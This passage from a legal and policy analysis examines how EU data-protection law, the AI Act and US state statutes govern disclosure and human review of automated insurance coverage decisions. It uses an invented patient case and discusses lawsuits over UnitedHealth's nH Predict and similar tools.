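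Changing the ban to a permission would have had little effect by itself, because a rule that forbids a decision unless a condition holds allows the same decisions as a rule that permits it only where the condition holds. The wording could still matter in court, because European judges usually interpret exceptions to a protective rule strictly. The necessity clause would have changed more. Under WP251, an organisation has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work, and that method can be human judgment. Under the Commission's preamble, it would have had to compare only equally effective automated methods. Most routine decisions about whether to offer a contract, and on what terms, could then have qualified.

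The proposal's effect on disclosure is harder to predict than either side suggests. If organisations could easily automate decisions lawfully, they would have less reason to hire people to sign the software's decisions, and more of them might admit to full automation and give the required notices. EDRi's prediction is also plausible, since a company that automates to save money has no incentive to fund careful reviews for people who ask for them. Neither the Commission's text nor the later Council drafts define how much a human must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated, so the proposal does not solve the problem of nominal reviewers.

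Member states negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. Its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026) deleted the rewrite and the preamble passage explaining it. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and recommended that governments reject any attempt to reopen the article.

They reopened it within two months. At the request of several delegations, the Council of the EU's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), brought back an amendment to Article 22 but kept the prohibition and the right not to be subject to such decisions. The point about contracts moved to the preamble, which stated that an automated decision can be necessary even if software is not the only way to make it. A draft of 21 May from the Council of the EU (2026) took the same approach. Lenders and insurers can use the preamble to argue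 for their interpretation of the exception, but it lacks the force of a binding article. Barczentewicz regarded the outcome as a loss for that reason.

The package also included a Commission proposal to let organisations refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Someone who asks how software reached a decision usually wants to overturn it, and a company might call that another purpose. The Uber drivers, for example, used access requests to defend their rights at work. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reported a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the package would weaken employees' data protection rights. The Council's May draft was narrower than the Commission's text and required the organisation to demonstrate that the person intended to abuse the right.

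The package would also excuse some organisations with simple, low-risk data processing from giving notice when they collect data, if the person probably knows the basics already. In the May draft, this exemption does not apply to organisations that make automated decisions under Article 22(1), so people would still be told about solely automated decisions. But the exemption would depend on whether decisions count as solely automated, and a nominal reviewer can distort that classification. The draft also excludes sensitive data from the exemption, so a health insurer could not use it.

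In December 2026 none of this is law, and the original Article 22 still applies. EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The Council's exact wording on Article 22 is in that document, number 14756/26, as the May text was only a draft. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

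Talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. A joint draft report by two of Parliament's committees largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October. The Council and the committees are both inclined to keep the prohibition, so the Commission's original version seems unlikely to pass unchanged, though the contract exception could still become easier to use.

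### The AI Act's separate duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 26(11), an organisation must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Because the duty covers assistance, it applies however much of the case a human reviewer reads, which removes the incentive to add a reviewer in name only.

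Article 26(11) also doesn't specify when the organisation must notify people, and it requires the organisation to tell them only that it uses the system. The Act's preamble adds that the organisation should tell people the system's purpose, the type of decisions it makes and that they have a right to an explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right goes beyond the GDPR because it can apply even if a human properly weighed the system's output. It applies only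 where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it mainly helps people affected by decisions that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

Both duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed at least the first. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Barczentewicz describes. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council adopted this law on 29 June 2026. The new date covers Article 26(11), which Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* lists among the provisions given a fixed date.

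It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The Commission drafted the postponement to cover the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a later chapter on enforcement and remedies. On a literal reading, the right to an explanation may therefore have applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles this, organisations that ignore Article 86 before that date may be breaking the law, though people can't count on it to get an explanation.

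### The patient's case under EU law

Suppose the patient with the broken hip lives in an EU country where a private insurer provides publicly funded cover under a government contract. The insurer ends cover for the nursing facility on day 17, the date the software predicted at admission. This is plainly a decision, and it has a legal effect because it ends an entitlement. WP251 also gives access to health services as an example of a similarly significant matter.

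The result then depends on what the physician did before signing on day 14, which the case leaves open. If the physician read only the one-page summary, the decision would probably count as solely automated under WP251, because the physician had the authority and competence to refuse but didn't consider all the relevant data. The insurer would probably reply that the care coordinator had seen the therapy notes, including the chest infection, and could have held the case back. A court that followed the Uber ruling would expect evidence that the coordinator's reading could really have changed the date. Other cases in which coordinators had asked for more days and physicians had agreed would help the insurer.

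If software made the decision, the insurance contract would not be a sufficient legal basis, because the tool used the patient's diagnosis and mobility, which are health data. Explicit consent must be free, and it is doubtful that a patient consents freely when cover depends on it. The insurer would need a law that authorised such decisions and protected patients. German law, for example, permits some automated health insurance decisions that apply binding fee rules, but a prediction about length of stay is not a fee rule. Without such a law, the decision would be unlawful even if the insurer had disclosed everything. The Digital Omnibus would not change this, because the Commission's proposal eased the contract exception but left the rule on health data unchanged.

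If the physician requested the full record and weighed it, Article 22 and its disclosure duties probably don't apply. The patient might still rely on *SCHUFA* by showing that cover ends on the predicted day in almost all cases. That argument is strongest if the contractor is an independent business that sells its predictions to insurers, as a credit agency sells scores. If the contractor only processes data on the insurer's instructions, there is no gap in legal protection between two companies, and the patient would be asking a court to extend the judgment.

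On the facts most favourable to the patient, the insurer should have disclosed the automated decision-making when it collected the data, at enrolment or admission. But even on those facts, the GDPR does not require the letter of day 15 to mention it. The patient could make an access request that day, but the insurer would normally have a month to answer, so the reply could lawfully arrive around day 45, four weeks after the cover ended.

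Under the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet*, the insurer would have to explain how the tool used the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and mobility to arrive at 17 days, perhaps by showing how many days a different level of mobility would have produced. An honest account of the procedure would also reveal that nobody ran the tool again after the infection, which would help the patient more than any description of the model.

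From December 2027, the patient should also learn about the tool under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, even if the physician reviewed the case well. Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, including healthcare services. A patient with a purely private policy might not get this notice, because for private health insurance the annex lists systems that assess risk and set prices. A tool that helps decide when to stop paying for a stay doesn't do either of these in the ordinary sense.

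## What US state insurance laws require

No general US law corresponds to Article 22 of the GDPR, so state legislatures have regulated AI in health insurance one bill at a time. *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (Tahir and Sausser, 2026) reports that at least six states had such laws by the end of 2025. California and Illinois passed theirs in 2024, and Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed in 2025. Several more states acted in 2026. Most of these laws require a qualified person to take part when an insurer refuses care. Far fewer require the insurer to tell the patient that software was also involved, and a general statement outside the refusal letter usually satisfies those that do.

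Published summaries of these laws contradict each other, so anyone who has to comply is safer reading the statutes. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, call Georgia's law SB 544, but it is SB 444 (LegiPlex, *Georgia Senate Bill SB444*, 2026). The list in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) leaves out Minnesota, while Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) covers Minnesota's law but not Iowa's or Washington's. The summaries disagree more seriously about what insurers must disclose and to whom.

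The table starts with laws that mainly require a human decision, followed by laws that require disclosing the use of AI, reporting to the regulator, or describing the reviewer. Washington appears twice because its law includes two of these requirements.

| State | Bill | Effective | Main duty | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1120 | 1 January 2025 | A licensed clinician makes the final decision on medical necessity | Regulators, if they inspect |
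| Arizona | HB 2175 | Enacted 2025 | The medical director personally reviews each medical-necessity denial | Nobody named |
| Texas | SB 815 | Enacted 2025 | No automated system may make an adverse determination, even partly | Regulator, if it inspects |
| Georgia | SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A person reviews the case, with a clinical peer taking part, before any denial | Nobody named |
| Colorado | HB26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews denials; the insurer discloses where it uses AI and how people oversee it | State agencies |
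| Nebraska | LB 77 | Enacted 2025 | Disclose the use of AI in reviewing care | Providers, members, the public |
| Minnesota | 2026 law | 25 August 2026 | Disclose the use of AI in reviewing care | Members, the state |
| Alabama | SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Disclose the use of AI in policies and procedures; certify compliance each year | Nobody named for the disclosure; the state for the certificate |
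| Utah | SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Disclose the use of AI in reviewing requests | Members, network providers, the state, the public |
| Maryland | HB 820 | 1 October 2025 | Report each quarter whether software was used in adverse decisions | Regulator |
| Washington | SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Report each year the share of denials that AI aided | Regulator |
| Washington | SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Give the reviewer's credentials in the denial notice | Member and provider |
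| Iowa | HF 2635 | Requests from 1 January 2027 | Attest to the reviewer's qualifications | Provider only |

### A person has to take part in the denial

California's law bars insurers from using AI as the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A licensed clinician who is competent in the clinical issues must make the final decision. Many later laws use similar "sole means" or "sole basis" wording. An insurer can formally satisfy a rule against relying solely on software by having a physician sign whatever the software proposes.

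State laws differ considerably in what they require of the reviewing physician. The Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* prohibits software from issuing an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates", and from superseding the peer's judgment. The bill doesn't specify what participating involves. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) is more demanding, requiring the reviewer to evaluate the specific clinical issues by considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. A physician who read only a one-page summary that omitted a chest infection would have trouble showing that they had done this.

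Earlier versions of Arizona's bill were about AI, but the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) notes that the final law requires the medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Utah's law contains similar wording. One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI. It also covers recommendations from people, such as the care coordinator's in the invented case.

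Texas has gone furthest. According to the American Medical Association, its law bars companies that review care for insurers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", though they may use one for administrative support or to detect fraud. If every company followed a strict reading of the law, no machine would play a part in denials, so there would be nothing to disclose. But an insurer might argue that a tool that only reminds staff to look at a case on day 13 is administrative support, even if coverage almost always ends soon afterwards.

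Maryland's law has a similar tension. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025) does not let software "deny, delay or modify" care, but requires insurers to report whether they used software in an adverse decision. Legislators evidently expected software to contribute to denials that people then made.

Several states also regulate what the software may rely on. Maryland, Colorado and Washington forbid it to base a determination solely on data about groups of patients. The tool in the invented case might comply, because it also used the patient's own details at admission. Alabama's stricter version requires insurers to certify that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset to make determinations". Read literally, that would rule out any model trained on past patients, which the legislature is very unlikely to have intended.

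### Telling people about the software

The Alabama Legislature cut most of the notice requirement from its bill before passing it. According to its synopsis, the original bill would have required insurers to tell members that they used AI in making coverage determinations. The enacted version, *SB63* (2026), requires a "prominent written disclosure" about AI in the insurer's "policies and procedures" but doesn't require the insurer to send those documents to anyone. Manatt Health nevertheless describes the law as requiring disclosure to members, and Becker's reports that insurers must disclose when they use AI in the review process. Some insurers may do both, but the statute doesn't clearly require either.

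The duty is also hard to enforce. Alabama's insurance department can penalise violations of the subsection on how insurers make decisions, but the disclosure duty is in the next subsection. Under another clause, an attestation by an insurer's authorised representative satisfies both subsections, and the representative may reasonably rely on internal policies and outside vendors. One of the requirements is that a clinician make every medical-necessity denial, so on a literal reading an executive's attestation can satisfy that requirement.

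The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) requires disclosure to the state insurance department, on the insurer's website, to every provider in the insurer's network, and to each member. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) mentions only the department and the website. The duty concerns the insurer's general practice, and the act sets no time or form for the disclosure. A separate provision requires a denial notice to include a detailed explanation of the decision, the billing codes approved and denied, and how to appeal, but it does not mention AI. An insurer can therefore comply without mentioning software in the refusal itself, as with privacy notices under the GDPR.

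Utah's insurers must also post the notice on their websites, so people can see it before they join a plan. The websites will also have statistics on denials and the outcomes of appeals, which are probably more informative than the notice. Nebraska and Minnesota require disclosure to members as well. As the Kansas researchers and Manatt Health describe them, these laws, like Utah's, concern the use of AI in the review process generally, not in a particular decision.

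Bills that would have gone further have failed. The Louisiana Legislature's *SB No. 246* (2026), which would have required insurers to tell the member and the state when they used AI "in any part of a coverage determination", died in May 2026. In Maryland, a sponsor withdrew a bill that would have required human review of grievances about AI-assisted denials, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that included disclosure to regulators, clinicians and patients on request, according to Tahir and Sausser. These failures don't prove that legislators object to notice itself, because bills fail for many reasons and the one Newsom vetoed also contained other mandates.

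Even so, requiring a clinician seems to be politically easier than requiring a notice. Washington's bill passed both chambers with no votes against it. This is likely partly because few insurers in the NAIC's survey already used AI to review requests for denial, so most could accept a clinician requirement without changing much. A notice in each refusal letter would be new for nearly all of them and would give patients something to complain about.

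### Reporting to the regulator

Maryland's AI reporting duty comes from HB 820, passed in 2025, though Silverboard and colleagues attribute it to HB 1563, passed in 2026. The confusion is understandable because the 2026 act, the Maryland General Assembly's *Emergency Room Services and Post–Acute Care* (2026), reprints the whole reporting section, including the existing clause on AI. The act adds a requirement that the commissioner's annual summary cover denials of care after a hospital stay, including admissions to skilled nursing facilities. The state regulator's summary, the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-14* (2026), lists no new AI reporting duty.

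Maryland's first quarterly reports on the new form were due on 30 January 2026, according to ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting*. In Washington, insurers with at least 1% of the state's health premiums had to file their first annual figures by 1 October 2026. Those figures covered the previous plan year, before the law took effect, so insurers that kept no record of AI use that year would have had to reconstruct it.

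The two states' figures aren't directly comparable. Maryland's question covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", which could include a simple program that checks a billing code against a list. Washington's covers only AI, which its law defines in terms of machine learning. An insurer might use a simple program to check every request and a trained model to sort the difficult ones for staff. It could report software in all of its Maryland denials but might report no AI in its Washington denials, if it took the view that sorting a request doesn't "aid" the denial that follows. Neither law specifies how much a tool must contribute before it counts.

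How much the public will learn is also uncertain. In Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), the sponsor's office said that the commissioner would use the data to publish an annual report on trends. The statute requires that report to include total requests, approvals and denials, but not the share that AI aided. Maryland's commissioner must base an annual summary on the quarterly reports, but the law doesn't require a separate figure for AI. Both regulators could choose to publish the AI figures.

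The percentage of denials that involved AI would be of limited use by itself. If AI aided 40% of an insurer's denials, its clinicians could be using a good research tool carefully, or they could be approving whatever the software suggests. It would be more useful to compare how often denials made with software are reversed with how often other denials are. Maryland's regulator has some of the data for this, because the state already collects the outcomes of grievances and the number of denials overturned on reconsideration, but the law doesn't require insurers to link those figures to their use of AI.

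Colorado requires insurers to describe their use of AI instead of reporting a percentage. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of its 2026 act, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, insurers must tell state agencies where in the process they will use AI, how people oversee adverse decisions and how they keep audit information. Patients don't receive this description, but a regulator who reads it can at least ask whether the reviewer sees the case before or after the software suggests an answer.

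### Describing the reviewer

Washington's legislature found that it is "not always transparent who the decision maker is" when an insurer decides on coverage. It therefore required denial notices to give the patient and the provider the credentials, board certifications and specialties of whoever "had clinical oversight over the determination", though not the person's name. The phrase "clinical oversight" could include a senior physician who supervises the department and never opened the file, although another part of the law requires a licensed professional to evaluate each case.

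The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* is more detailed but requires less disclosure to the patient. If a physician requested the care, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty may deny it or approve a lower level of care. The provider then receives a statement of the specific reasons, signed by that reviewer, and a written attestation that the reviewer is trained to treat the condition. The attestation covers the reviewer's board certifications, expertise and education but leaves out personally identifiable information. The patient receives only an explanation of how to appeal.

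National Law Review gives 1 July 2026 as the effective date of Iowa's law. That appears to be right for the law's limit on AI, but its section on attestations applies only to requests made on or after 1 January 2027. Providers in Iowa will also be able to demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer, and that conversation must happen within seven business days of the denial notice.

These disclosures can help patients appeal. A patient with a broken hip who learns that the reviewer is a dermatologist, for example, has a good argument. But a specialist in the right field can still sign without reading the record, and neither state requires the insurer to disclose what the reviewer examined or whether software had already proposed an answer.

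Suppose the patient in the invented case had a plan that these states regulate, and the nursing facility had asked for more days. In Washington, the refusal would describe the physician, perhaps as board-certified in family medicine. In Iowa, the facility would receive the signed reasons and could pass them on. In Utah, the patient would receive a detailed explanation and might remember a general notice about AI from months before. None of these states would require the insurer to disclose that, when the patient was admitted, a tool had predicted a 17-day stay.

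If the facility had not asked for more days, some of the laws might not apply. Iowa's attestation and Washington's credential requirement apply only when an insurer denies a prior authorization request, and an insurer could argue that letting an approved stay run out is not a denial. California's law avoids this problem by covering decisions made before, during or after care.

### Whether a required sign-off changes much

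Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, doubts that these laws will achieve much. Most of the state legislation Schwarcz has seen requires a human to sign off on what AI proposes but doesn't clearly specify what signing off involves or how much review is enough, Schwarcz told Tahir and Sausser. Over time, people tend to get a little lazy and approve whatever the computer suggests.

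Georgia's law fits this description well. The laws in Washington, Arizona and Utah fit it less well, because Washington's specifies what the reviewer must consider and the other two require independent judgment. Even in those states, an inspector would have trouble proving a violation. A reviewer who says "I considered the history" is hard to contradict without a record of which documents they opened and for how long, or of how often they disagree with the software. Washington lets the commissioner audit insurers' AI policies and procedures, so a regulator there could press for such records, but could also accept the reviewer's signature without them.

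Penalties may not deter insurers much either. Alabama's insurance department can fine an insurer at most $5,000 per violation, and only when violations are frequent enough to indicate a general business practice. It can also suspend the insurer's licence in those circumstances, which would be a much more serious threat if large insurers believed it would happen to them.

Insurers reply that the concern about automated denials is misplaced. Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, told a congressional committee in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", and a spokesperson said the company's claims-denial process "is not powered by AI". If that is true of most insurers, laws against denials by AI alone will prevent few denials. But whether it is true depends heavily on what "AI" means. A simple program that matches diagnosis codes to procedures uses no machine learning, but it can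 reject claims that nobody has read. Learning that the program wasn't AI would not help the patients it harmed, which is a good reason for disclosure duties to cover software in general.

Insurers also object to the burden of complying with many different laws. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told Tahir and Sausser that dealing with a patchwork of rules takes time away from getting patients the right care. AHIP, a larger trade group, wants a "consistent, national approach" based on federal policy. The objection has some merit, since an insurer that operates in all the states in the table would face several definitions of AI and different recipients for almost every disclosure.

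State requirements for human review are broadly similar, so one careful review process could satisfy most of them. When state legislators and regulators considered writing model laws that every state could copy, insurers also opposed those, according to the American Medical Association, whose members have a dispute with insurers over prior authorization. Industry representatives called one such model premature. Insurers may sincerely prefer a federal rule, but until Congress passes one, opposing a common state model preserves the patchwork of state laws they complain about.

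### Life and motor insurance

Outside health insurance, states have relied more on guidance to companies. The NAIC has published a model bulletin reminding insurers that existing laws, such as those on unfair trade practices, apply to decisions they make with AI. It describes how insurers should govern their systems and what information regulators may ask for. According to the American Medical Association, 24 states had adopted it by August 2025. The bulletin calls for insurers to have procedures for notifying affected consumers that AI systems are in use, but it isn't enforceable as law, so a driver who never received a notice could not sue under it.

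Colorado has had binding rules for life insurers since November 2023. The Kansas researchers explain that these insurers must report how they review AI models and their use of outside consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity, and must have a framework for managing the risks. The state scheduled similar rules for motor and health insurers for October 2025. As the researchers describe them, the reports help the regulator oversee insurers. They do not tell applicants whether software or an underwriter set the price.

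### People the state laws do not reach

Many employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurance company only to run the plan. Schwarcz points out that states cannot regulate these self-insured plans because only the federal government has that power. Two people could therefore receive the same refusal from the same insurer, and only one of them would have any rights under state law. Washington's law doesn't yet cover people in Medicaid managed care either, although its legislature said it wants to extend the protections to them as soon as feasible.

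The federal government has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that proposed suing states with "excessive" AI regulation and restricting some of their federal funding. Carmel Shachar, a health policy scholar at Harvard Law School, told Tahir and Sausser that a challenge to the order would very likely succeed, because the power to override state law generally comes from Congress, which has twice declined to use it here. The order evidently didn't deter the legislatures much, since every 2026 law in the table passed after it.

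In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's general law on AI and discrimination, and a court suspended enforcement. Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one. According to Manatt Health, companies can now generally meet its consumer notice requirement by posting a notice on a website, and the law exempts most organisations covered by the federal health privacy statute, which include health insurers. The lawsuit did not challenge Colorado's separate law on insurance denials. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but not laws on their use, so it would not affect the insurance statutes. A Senate draft would override state AI laws more broadly.

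None of these state laws covers the patient in the invented case, because older federal law displaces state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, except for rules on licensing and solvency. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) notes that the new state statutes generally apply to commercial and Medicaid plans, while federal rules govern Medicare Advantage. Courts have had to decide separately whether federal law also blocks patients from suing Medicare Advantage plans under state law.

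The federal rules, like the state ones, do not require insurers to tell patients that an algorithm was used. Since January 2024, CMS has let Medicare Advantage plans use algorithms but has required them to base medical necessity decisions on "the circumstances of each specific individual". A physician or other professional with suitable expertise must review a denial. CMS later proposed that plans provide services equitably whether people or automated systems make the decisions, but it left this out of its final rule of April 2025. The patient is therefore entitled to a review by a qualified professional before cover ends, but not to a notice that the end date came from a prediction.

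## Lawsuits over promises that a doctor would decide

UnitedHealth and Humana promised in writing that clinicians would make coverage decisions for their Medicare Advantage plans. Members of both insurers' plans have sued, alleging that software made those decisions instead. People in employer health plans that Cigna runs have brought a similar case. All three lawsuits depend on the insurers' own wording, so an insurer that never said who makes its decisions would be much harder to sue in this way.

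### Medicare's rules on denials

CMS issued the current rule on who may deny care in April 2023, though federal rules already required a person to review such denials. To decide whether care is medically necessary, a plan must consider the member's medical history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) in the UnitedHealth case.

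In February 2024, CMS answered insurers' questions about how these rules apply to software. A plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it may not end cover based on the prediction alone. It has to reassess the patient before sending notice that cover is ending, and may end cover only if the patient no longer meets Medicare's conditions for that level of care. The proposal on automated systems that CMS dropped in April 2025 would not have settled how closely a reviewer must look at a case.

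In the hypothetical case, the plan would say that the care coordinator and the physician had reassessed the patient. The guidance doesn't specify how thorough a reassessment must be, or whether a physician's reading of a one-page summary counts as one.

An appeal wouldn't answer that question either, because the independent reviewer decides whether the patient still needs skilled care and can reverse a denial without finding out who or what made it. Members who object to how a plan decides therefore need another route, and they can sue over promises in the plan's own documents that a doctor would decide.

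### Three cases at an early stage

| Case | Type of plan | Software | Promise the plaintiffs rely on | Claims that judges let proceed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Medicare Advantage | nH Predict | Clinical staff and physicians make decisions | Breach of contract; breach of the duty of good faith |
| *Barrows v. Humana* | Medicare Advantage | nH Predict | Medical professionals assess each case individually | The same two; unjust enrichment; fraud |
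| *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* | Employer plans | PxDx | A medical director decides what is medically necessary | Breach of fiduciary duty (three plaintiffs); unfair competition under California law (two plaintiffs) |

The insurers had asked the judges to dismiss these cases before either side presented its full evidence. At that stage, a judge generally assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A claim that proceeds is worth investigating, but the insurer may still disprove it.

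### The allegations against UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in the spring of 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and the family paid for almost a year of care until Lokken died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry. Lokken's estate and other members sued in November 2023 and want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's plans who lost benefits in the same way. Some plaintiffs allegedly had to pay up to $70,000 for continuing care, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

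The tool in the case, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a contractor that UnitedHealth bought in 2020 and that also works for other insurers. It compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of physicians' judgment and threatened to fire employees who departed from them. They also allege that the company knew the tool was inaccurate, because patients won over 90% of appeals against claim denials. They say that when a patient won, UnitedHealth immediately issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages of appeal so that none got to court.

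Potter describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to an average across many patients, staff could have extended some stays as long as shorter ones balanced them, but they would still have had a reason to treat an extra week for one patient as a problem. The documents would be important evidence of pressure on staff, though they can't show how anyone decided a particular plaintiff's case.

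### Why most of the claims failed and the contract claims survived

The plaintiffs brought seven claims, all under state law, and Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of them in February 2025. Medicare members must normally complete a four-level appeals process before a court can hear their case, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. Tunheim excused them, reasoning that nobody could complete the process if UnitedHealth really did answer each successful appeal with a new denial and pay off the rest. He also reasoned that patients who went without care in the meantime might suffer harm that no later payment could repair.

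The larger obstacle was pre-emption, the principle by which Medicare's standards displace most state law on these plans. Until December 2003, the standards overrode only inconsistent state laws, but Congress then removed that condition. A state-law claim can now fail because the state law covers the same subject as a federal standard, even if the two are consistent.

This defeated the claim that UnitedHealth had acted in bad faith as an insurer, because the court would have had to judge whether the denials, and the use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable. Medicare's rules already govern how plans make such decisions. Claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes failed for the same reason. The Oregon claim's complaint about inadequate notice of denials also failed, because federal rules cover the timing and content of those notices. A state law requiring Medicare Advantage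 plans to mention software in a denial letter would probably fail in the same way.

The contract claims survived because of a sentence in UnitedHealth's Evidence of Coverage, the documents that set out a plan's terms for its members: "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services" that members receive. To rule on that sentence, the court only has to compare what UnitedHealth wrote with what it did, without interpreting Medicare's rules or deciding how much care anyone needed. The claim that UnitedHealth breached its duty of good faith relies on the same promise. In June 2025, Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

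UnitedHealth faces a trial partly because it described its decision-makers, so under this reasoning the easiest way for another insurer to avoid one may be to delete the description. An insurer could also protect itself by disclosing that it uses AI. Tunheim noted that the documents described clinicians as the decision-makers "without mention of any artificial intelligence", so a sentence disclosing the tool would have made the claim much weaker. Because contract law allows either approach, lawmakers will have to require disclosure if they want members to know who decides.

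The promise is also narrower than it may seem. "Clinical services staff" could include nurses and therapists, so the plaintiffs may not win just by showing that no physician read a file. The wording doesn't rule out software either, since a nurse who consults a prediction can still make the decision. The plaintiffs need to show that the tool replaced the judgment of the people in the process, which is why the alleged threats of dismissal matter.

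### UnitedHealth's account of the same process

UnitedHealth says that only physicians deny care and that they don't rely on nH Predict to do so. Its fullest explanation is in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which draws on written declarations by two witnesses. According to this filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists. About 1,500 of them handle patients already in a facility. Coordinators may approve more care but may not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, who is a licensed physician.

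NaviHealth has about 122 medical directors. According to the filing, they review each member's clinical information individually. When they join, physicians who specialise in each type of facility train them for eight to twelve weeks, partly on how to apply Medicare's criteria. Under those rules, for example, a patient does not qualify for a nursing facility if they need therapy only occasionally or could get it just as well at home.

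In this account, nH Predict is a planning tool. It estimates how long patients will stay, how much function they will regain and how much help they will need afterwards, and it shows where similar patients went next. A coordinator who expects a patient to go home in two weeks can arrange home care and order safety equipment in time. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's physicians have never relied on the tool to refuse admissions, and that coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023. The company also quotes CMS's comment, in the April 2023 rule, that tools for reviewing care can "reduce inappropriate utilization".

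If this description is accurate, nH Predict is decision support, and it is useful because patients do badly when nobody has planned for their discharge. Tunheim recorded in 2025 that UnitedHealth denied any use of nH Predict, but the 2026 filing describes how coordinators use it. The parties now disagree mainly about whether its predictions determined the result.

According to the filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary, although UnitedHealth says they choose the final date by clinical judgment. At each review, the coordinator either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician. The tool can therefore affect when cover ends even if the physician never sees its prediction. In the invented case, for example, the coordinator acted on day 13 because the predicted date was near.

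This isn't improper in itself, since somebody has to choose a review date and Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if coordinators and physicians let the date decide the outcome, so that patients usually lost coverage when it arrived. UnitedHealth's declarations describe what staff are supposed to do, and the plaintiffs will need internal records to show that staff acted differently.

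### The evidence UnitedHealth must hand over

The two sides fought over those records until March 2026, when *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs most of what they wanted. UnitedHealth had already produced nearly 55,000 pages, but it objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when naviHealth began working for its Medicare Advantage plans. The court ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies and training materials on nursing facility claims from January 2017 onwards, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after naviHealth began that work.

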